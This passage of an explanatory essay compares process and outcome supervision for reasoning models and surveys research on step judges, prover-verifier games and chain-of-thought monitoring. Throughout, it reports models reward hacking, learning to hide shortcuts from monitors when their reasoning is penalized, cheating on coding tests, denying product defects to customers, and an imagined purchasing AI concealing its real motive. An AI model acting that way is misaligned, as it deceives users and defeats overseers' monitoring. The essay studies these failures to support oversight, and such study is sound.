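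Training is more likely to push the model away from B while the model is still learning it. If B succeeds only 20% of the time, its opening earns 0.20 against A's 0.80, a gap of 0.60 compared with 0.40 under outcome supervision. On a problem that neither method has solved, outcome supervision favors neither, but the good-prefix rule gives A's opening 0.5 and B's 0, so training moves the model toward A. A judge that can't recognize a new method therefore does the most harm on unsolved problems, where the rule is otherwise most useful.

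How often this happens depends on how often the judge reports an error too early. Liu and colleagues tested their judge on 1,700 *ProcessBench* solutions with wrong answers. It correctly identified the first error in 63% of them, flagged an earlier step in 25%, flagged a later step in 7% and found no error in the rest. They regard flagging a step too early as harmless because the model still earns credit only for correct steps. That is reasonable for ordinary solutions, but a judge that tends to flag unfamiliar steps will withhold credit from new methods in particular.

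*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related rule that uses step scores to rank failed solutions. It subtracts the failed group's average from each score, so scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become bonuses of 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The step scores therefore can't raise the average reward for failed solutions, but an unusual near miss can still receive a lower reward than a conventional one.

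### When the step scores and the result disagree

Leaving successful solutions alone protects new methods, but it also protects bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck, as in the solution of 3(x + 2) = 21 whose errors canceled out. This is common in small models. *Beyond Correctness* reports flawed reasoning in 26% of the correct solutions in a sample from a 7-billion-parameter math model, with Claude as the judge. A developer who wants to catch these cases has to have a judge check successful solutions too, then decide what to do with the ones it flags.

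*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) proposes ignoring conflicts between the judgment of a step and the judgment of the whole solution. Its rule, Selective Advantage, compares each solution with the average for its group and keeps the training signal for a step only when the two judgments agree.

| Solution's overall score | Judge marks the step correct | Judge marks the step incorrect |
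|---|---|---|
| Above average | Encourage the step | No signal |
| Below average | No signal | Discourage the step |

If the overall score were based on the true answer, a successful solution that swapped votes would usually score above average. A judge who disliked the swap could stop training from encouraging that step but could not make training discourage it. Swapping could still become rarer over time, because training would encourage every step of the familiar solutions.

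In *ScalePRM*, however, the judge also sets the overall score, because Rahman and colleagues wanted a method that works without known answers. The judge reviews the steps and then decides whether the solution is correct. If it marks the swap as an error, it will probably fail the whole solution too. The step and overall judgments then agree, so training discourages the swap. Selective Advantage protects an unfamiliar but correct solution only if something other than the judge establishes that it is correct.

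Selective Advantage still did well on ordinary problems. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0% on three sets of competition problems, compared with 41.1% when training used only the judge's overall verdict and 38% when it used the true answers. Two of those sets have only 30 problems each, which makes the ranking less certain. The version trained on true answers also had no step scores, so that comparison changes two things at once.

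The model could exploit this rule as well. Without a penalty for extra steps, it wrote longer and longer solutions, and the judge caught fewer of their errors, so there were few conflicts left to ignore. When Rahman and colleagues instead divided the reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step.

*Beyond Correctness* discards solutions whose step scores conflict with their final answers. The method generates more attempts than it needs, ranks the correct ones by average step score and trains on the highest-ranked. A correct but unfamiliar solution with low step scores isn't penalized, but the model doesn't learn from it either. The paper warns that process reward models often misjudge rarely seen responses to difficult problems.

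Its figures also show how much good reasoning such a filter can remove. Discarding the lower half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding a random half would have removed 50%, so the judge helped only moderately. The filter also removed about 44% of the sound solutions, which made up roughly two-thirds of everything discarded. The models still became more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, presumably because plenty of sound solutions remained. If a method appears in only one or two attempts, the filter could remove every example of it.

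*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) makes a smaller correction when training AI agents to analyze data. The reward combines the true outcome with the average step score, and the true outcome replaces the judge's score for the last step when the two differ. This does little to offset a low score for an unusual step in the middle. With ten steps and half the weight on the step scores, correcting the last score changes the reward by at most 0.05.

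### Labels only where the judge is unsure

Developers can also try to make the judge less likely to reject good steps. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) save on labels by requesting them only where a PRM is uncertain. They give the PRM several scoring heads. A stronger model labels a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average score is between 0.05 and 0.95 or their scores differ by more than a small amount.

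With 100,000 solutions, a PRM trained with this method matched the *ProcessBench* score of one trained on every label, with half as many labels. Duan and colleagues then applied the method to about 1.06 million solutions and skipped 47% of them. The resulting PRM scored 75.0, compared with 74.3 for the best earlier PRM of its size, and had about a fifth of the labeling cost.

Saving labels this way works well when the judge's scores show uncertainty on the steps it misjudges. But if every member of the panel gives the vote swap a score of 0.02, the solution never goes for labeling unless an earlier step looked uncertain, and the PRM keeps rejecting the swap.

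*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain the problem. If q is the probability that a step is correct, the amount a PRM can expect to learn from the step's label is proportional to

q × (1 − q)

This is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and only about 0.02 when q is 0.02, so uncertain steps look far more useful to label. But the formula assumes that q is accurate. If a judge gives a valid step 0.02, the corresponding quantity for the label "correct" is (1 − 0.02)², or about 0.96. The most instructive labels can therefore be for steps that an uncertainty rule never selects.

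Taking a majority vote among judges removes occasional mistakes, but it makes a mistake more consistent when most of the judges tend to make it. To make training labels for their own PRM, Rahman and colleagues had a model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. If the checks err independently and each wrongly rejects a familiar step 10% of the time, at least nine of the 16 will almost never reject it. If each wrongly rejects an unfamiliar step 70% of the time, at least nine will reject it 93% of the time.

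Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, adjust PRM scores to better match the chance that a partial solution will reach the correct answer. This makes a PRM's uncertainty more useful, but scores that are right on average can still be wrong for a small group. Suppose a PRM gives 1,000 partial solutions a score of 0.1 and 100 of them succeed. The scores are perfectly calibrated, even if 20 of the solutions use an unfamiliar method and all 20 succeed.

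A developer could look for this blind spot by requesting labels for a random sample of confident rejections. Where answers are known, it would be more efficient to start with steps that the judge confidently rejects in solutions that reach the correct answer. Some of those solutions will get there by luck, but any valid method that the judge doesn't recognize should appear among them once it starts producing correct answers.

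### A solver and a translator

All these methods still let a judge influence how the model reasons. The alternative is to have one model solve the problem without step supervision and another explain the solution. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee call the first model the solver and the second the translator. In the original prover-verifier game, one model did both jobs.

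Kim and Lee first trained the solver on grade-school math, rewarding only correct answers. Then they froze it. The translator reads the problem and the solver's working, and writes a new solution for a small verifier to check. It plays one of two roles:

- In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier.
- In the sneaky role, it knows the correct answer and must convince the verifier of a different one.

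The training rounds otherwise follow the original game. Kim and Lee prove that in an ideal version of the game, the outcome is stable if and only if the translator and verifier both behave correctly. The translator must always keep the solver's answer, and the verifier must accept every correct translation and reject every solution with a wrong answer, however persuasive.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
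| Solver before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator together | 56.9% |
| Single model trained in a version of the original game | 22.3% |

The step supervision did not harm the solver because it was not applied to it. The solver can keep a strange but reliable method even if the translator can't explain it. But the close match between 57.0% and 56.9% was largely a result of the design, since the translator loses reward for changing the answer. The 22.3% figure probably overstates the benefit of separating the models because the single model, like the original prover, could not reason before writing its solution.

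It is still unknown whether people would find the translations easier to check, because there were no tests with human readers. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples leaves out a step that readers need. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The final translator calculates 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator makes the same two calculations and answers 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to see which answer is right.

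The reward may also encourage the translator to make mistakes look convincing. When the solver is wrong, a translation that convinces the verifier slightly more than average earns just below zero, and Kim and Lee penalize very convincing translations more heavily. But a translation that convinces the verifier less than average earns −2, the lowest reward, even though it would give a reader the best warning.

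Another advantage of using two models is that the solver can be frozen, so rewards for the translation can't change it. If one model does both jobs, training can affect its reasoning even when only its final text is scored. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding safe-looking output can make the unscored reasoning look safe too, because the habit spreads to the reasoning and because safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, a post about the same work, reports that two changes to training reduced the problem, with task performance as good or better in two of three settings.

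### When an explanation is enough

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, and on new problems 99.8% of translations did. This is a much weaker standard than the usual one, which requires the written reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer. They instruct the translator to follow the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer and how convincing the text is. If the solver used the vote swap, the translator could present an ordinary count of cases instead without losing any reward.

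For a proof, this is usually good enough. The count of cases proves that the answer is 42, even if the solver guessed it. It gives readers a reliable answer but doesn't teach them the new method.

A plan is different when the reader also cares why the AI chose it. Suppose an AI that handles a company's purchasing is rewarded for quarterly profit. It recommends a supplier and explains that the supplier is cheap and delivers on time. Both claims are true, and the manager can check them. But the AI chose the supplier because its late invoices move costs into the next quarter. A judge who scored only the explanation would have no reason to object.

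The real reason matters partly because it would help the manager predict what the AI will do next. If a rival offered lower prices and faster delivery but billed promptly, the stated reasons would favor switching, but the real one might not. Such predictions don't matter for the proof, since its validity doesn't depend on what the solver does next.

A translator game would also be harder to run for the purchasing decision. Kim and Lee's verifier learned from problems with known answers, which showed when a convincing solution was wrong, but there is no known right answer for choosing a supplier. The manager could ask the translator for its best case for each option. If the cases were equally convincing, something outside the explanation must have determined the choice. The manager would then know that a reason was missing, but would still have to find it.

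For software, how much a reviewer needs explained depends on what the program can do. If it can only sort a list, an explanation of why it sorts correctly is enough. But if it also has access to customer records, a reviewer would want to know why the AI added an unexplained network connection, even if the sorting is correct.

MONA also scores an AI's proposed actions and not its thinking, but it tries to remove the bad motive by not rewarding the AI for later profit. A translator does not change the solver's incentives. To find out why the solver chose the supplier, the manager would have to examine the solver's own reasoning, and training the translator does not make that reasoning more readable or complete.

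## How much oversight the cost buys, and who will pay it

Supporters of step supervision hoped it would make a model's own reasoning easy to inspect. They also expected it to catch errors early and to stop training from rewarding good results reached by bad means. If it provided all three benefits, it might be worth losing some unfamiliar methods.

The evidence for process supervision is strongest for catching errors. In written math, good step judges find the first error in most flawed solutions, even at olympiad level. But a developer can get this benefit without training on the judge's scores. The judge can check finished solutions and send doubtful ones to a person, who may decide that an odd step is fine. This takes time, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid methods that the judge scores poorly.

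The evidence about AIs using bad means to get high scores is narrower. Ought argues that outcome measures can't fully distinguish things that seem good from things that are good, and that a capable enough AI will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is the easier way to a high score. MONA's experiments support the idea that removing the reward for later results removes this incentive, though only in three small tasks. The incentive remains if step scores are added to an outcome reward.

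People already learn a lot from inspecting reasoning that nobody supervised. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a second model can catch reward hacking in coding tasks far more effectively when it reads the chain of thought than when it sees only actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, in this way. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, when models exploit a flaw in their reward, their reasoning often makes this explicit, with phrases like "Let's hack".

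The same paper explains why they might be so open. When training rewards only the answer, it shapes the chain of thought only through the reasoning's contribution to that answer, so the reasoning can contain intentions that training would penalize in the output. If a judge also scores the reasoning, training shapes it directly and may make it look better but less informative.

### Penalizing an admission

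Suppose a model is writing a program that must pass some tests. If it tries to solve the task properly, it passes 50% of the time. If it takes a shortcut that exploits a flaw in the tests, it passes 90% of the time. The developer subtracts 0.6 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
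|---|---|---|
| Solves the task properly | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The penalty makes proper work more rewarding than an admitted shortcut, as the developer intended. But it also makes a silent shortcut more rewarding than an admitted one, which it wasn't before. If silent shortcuts are rare at first, light training may mostly increase proper work. Longer or stronger training creates more chances for silent shortcuts to appear and be reinforced.

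*CoT Monitoring* found that putting a monitor's verdict into the reward made agents more capable and better behaved with a small amount of optimization, but that with more optimization they learned to hide their intentions. The blogger thezvi concludes from this, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, that developers should never train on the signal they use to find out whether a model is misbehaving.

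Google reported a similar case in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and gives it as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says the run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

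| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who tracked only the wording of the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reward was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, since outcome rewards alone can teach a model to hack.

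The figures also suggest that the reasoning was still useful. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose by 26%, as the features in its solutions did. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801. The model used hacking terms much less often, but a careful reader could still have found some mention of nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

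### Judging whether a step is valid

If a judge marks the line "3x + 2 = 21" wrong, the model has to write a correct line to earn the lost reward, which also improves the solution because a proof needs its steps. But if a judge penalizes the sentence "the tests use only one list, so I'll return that list", the model can earn the reward by leaving out this admission and writing the same program, which works equally well without it.

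We can therefore learn little from Google's run about training a model to write valid proofs. It gives us a much stronger reason not to reward a model for reasoning that sounds honest or harmless, because a model can change how its reasoning sounds without changing what it does.

The distinction is less clear for a reasoning model, which writes rough work, normally including wrong guesses, before its solution. If a judge penalizes these guesses, the model may learn to write a tidy argument that no longer records what it tried. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* counts rewards for valid steps, short reasoning and an approved style as process supervision, and warns that any of them might make the reasoning less faithful. It also suggests that process supervision could make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

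A developer could score the steps of the final solution but not the rough work. This would preserve more of the evidence, though rewarding the output can still affect the reasoning behind it.

### Training a closer link

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, take a different approach. They train models so that the reasoning gives more information about the output, without rewarding any particular kind of reasoning. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and output. Leaving aside an adjustment for the output's length, each pair earns

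reward = log(p ÷ p̄)

where p is the output's probability after its own reasoning, and p̄ is its average probability after all the pieces of reasoning in the group.

Suppose a customer asks whether a kettle has any defects, and the model makes four attempts. One answers that the handle can come loose. If this answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning in the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If all four attempts reason only vaguely about being helpful, the answer is equally likely after each and the reward is zero.

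Anwar and colleagues added two safeguards. They capped the reward for the most informative quarter of attempts, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. They also penalized the model if its outputs after a given piece of reasoning differed too much from the original model's, which discourages it from giving ordinary words private meanings. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model gets no feedback about what a monitor would miss.

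They tested the method on a coding model that they had deliberately trained to cheat without revealing it.

| Coding model | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheats that the monitor catches | Other programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After training without the output penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After training with the output penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

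With both safeguards, the share of programs that cheated unnoticed fell from about 85% to 17%. Much of this improvement came from a change in behavior, as the model wrote different reasoning that its earlier version would also have turned into correct code. The training made the monitor more useful, but it still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

A second model had learned to deny product defects to customers. After the training, it denied 24.5% of defects, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. The method also helped with models that nobody had taught to hide anything. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, a small monitor predicted from partial reasoning whether the response would be safe. Its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

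This reward should penalize unfamiliar methods less than a step judge would. It depends on the model's own probabilities, so an unfamiliar method can get full reward if the reasoning leads clearly to the output. In the election problem, reasoning that sets out the vote swap would make a vote-swap solution much more likely than reasoning that counts cases would. But the reward doesn't require a person to understand the connection, so it can't guarantee readable reasoning.

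The main drawback is longer reasoning. On one set of ethical questions, the average length rose from about 33 sentences to 61. On graduate-level science questions, it rose from 71 to between 81 and 115, depending on how much the training allowed the outputs to change. In a separate experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained a model to reason briefly, which made it harder to monitor. Their method then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions, but only 24% on competition math. On the science questions, it also kept 80% of the savings in length. Accuracy held steady or improved on the two benchmarks they checked.

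These were controlled tests, and Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown whether the gains last through further training or extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. In 25 interviews for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, experts disagreed about whether a model trained to support oversight would still do so in real use.

### The pull toward outcomes

Even oversight that takes little extra work helps only if developers use it. Ought expected strong pressure to train on outcomes. It called outcome-based training an attractor, meaning a state that systems tend to move toward and then stay in. Suppose a developer builds a literature-review system in which one part decides whether a study is a randomized trial. The developer then adjusts every part to raise users' ratings of the final summaries. The summaries become more popular, but the part that identified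 randomized trials may now accept any study that makes a summary more appealing. Its answers would then no longer reliably indicate which studies are randomized trials, and nobody could check them separately.

Ought pointed to computer vision and language processing, where systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones and performed much better. It also said that leading AI companies had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and that their researchers tended to prefer training on outcomes even where it worked worse.

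But Ought thought process supervision could persist, because an advanced system built this way might protect its structure. If one part proposed adjusting the trial detector to raise user ratings, another would examine the proposal and reject it, because the change would take away the detector's clear role. Ought acknowledged that this attractor looks much narrower. It works only within an individual system, so a rival company can still build a different one, and it requires a fairly clear line between parts that have a meaningful role and parts that don't.

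Ought's other argument is more practical. If early advanced AI causes trouble, people will probably want process supervision for the most important uses, provided someone has already made it good enough. Laws on algorithmic transparency could add to the demand. Process supervision wouldn't have to replace outcome training entirely, since a world of mostly process-based systems with small amounts of outcome training might be safe enough.

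Outcome training has become central to reasoning models, as Ought expected in 2022. But these models also turned out to write reasoning that people could often follow. Developers can therefore train on outcomes and have a monitor read the reasoning, which gives them some oversight without the loss of accuracy that comes with step supervision. Where the monitor works well, it is hard to see why a developer would accept that loss.

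### What developers do now

OpenAI says it aims to avoid grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, which is close to the opposite of process supervision. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call the ability to monitor reasoning an important part of the company's safety strategy. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reaffirmed this policy after OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning. OpenAI found no clear harm but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make it less informative.

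An outside reviewer largely accepted this account. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added about deploying the models.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected far fewer training episodes for Opus 4.6. So three leading developers have made this mistake, which suggests that keeping reasoning away from the reward function takes more care than the policy implies.

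Some developers do use these rewards, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. Other design choices can also weaken monitoring. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI uses recurrent depth, the looping design behind Astra, which can make written reasoning less faithful. According to the report, this had not been a problem in practice with Astra. Still, OpenAI's choice suggests that a company can value monitoring and yet adopt a technique that puts it at risk.

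*Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results and use them when deciding what to train and release. If a model becomes harder to monitor during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. But the paper warns against promising unconditionally to protect current reasoning. If process supervision made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor, using it could be justified.

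A developer can make that trade sensibly only if it measures both effects. UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has unusually strong control over what its chain of thought contains. The benchmark that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model.

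### Paying in accuracy or in computation

A loss of accuracy shows up in public rankings, where the gaps between models can be small. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon and GPT-6 Astra both score 53 on an index of model ability, and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 52. A developer whose safety method lowered its model's score by even a few points could fall behind its rivals. The measured losses from keeping reasoning readable range from zero to about 20 points, so some versions would be much harder to sell than others.

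Extra computation is easier to absorb, because customers pay for a completed task and may not care how much text it took. Argon writes an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000, yet Artificial Analysis puts the cost per task at $1.99 for Argon and $3.26 for Astra. Without a temporary 50% discount, Argon would cost $3.98. The comparison shows that the market already tolerates differences in computation and price about as large as longer reasoning might require, though it doesn't show that Argon's longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

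Whether a customer should pay for more computation or accept lower accuracy depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose one form of oversight adds $2 of computation to each task and another lowers accuracy by five percentage points. If a failed task wastes $100 of an engineer's time, the lost accuracy costs $5 per task on average, so paying for computation is better. If a failure costs $10, the lost accuracy costs only 50 cents, so accepting it is better. The two options cost the same when a failure costs $40.

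Extra computation therefore suits valuable work, such as a software agent with access to customer records, as long as the user can wait. Lower accuracy is more tolerable in cheap, routine work where people can easily redo a failed task. Neither tradeoff is attractive in work such as chip design, where an unfamiliar method might be worth a great deal.

A customer might also decline to pay for any oversight, especially if other people would suffer the harm. Suppose one task in a million causes $10 million of damage to outsiders, and oversight would prevent half of these cases. Oversight would then prevent an average of $5 of damage per task at a cost of $2, but the customer would pay the $2 and get none of the benefit. This harm to outsiders is the strongest reason for a regulator to require oversight. A requirement would also stop careful developers from losing business to careless ones, at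 least among companies subject to the same law.

Regulators may accept a loss of accuracy where people are owed an explanation. They could, for example, require a bank to refuse loans only for reasons that applicants can understand and challenge, even if a model that is harder to explain predicted defaults slightly better. Because the reasons are part of such a decision, checking them is useful even when the AI is honest.

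But requiring a model's private reasoning to look acceptable could have the same effect as the penalty in Google's run. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes no recommendation on whether to show reasoning to users, because legal and reputational risks could push developers to train the reasoning to look safe. A regulator could require good reasons in the final answer and leave the reasoning behind it ungraded but open to auditors. Those auditors would also need to inspect the training process, because developers have accidentally graded reasoning they meant to leave alone.
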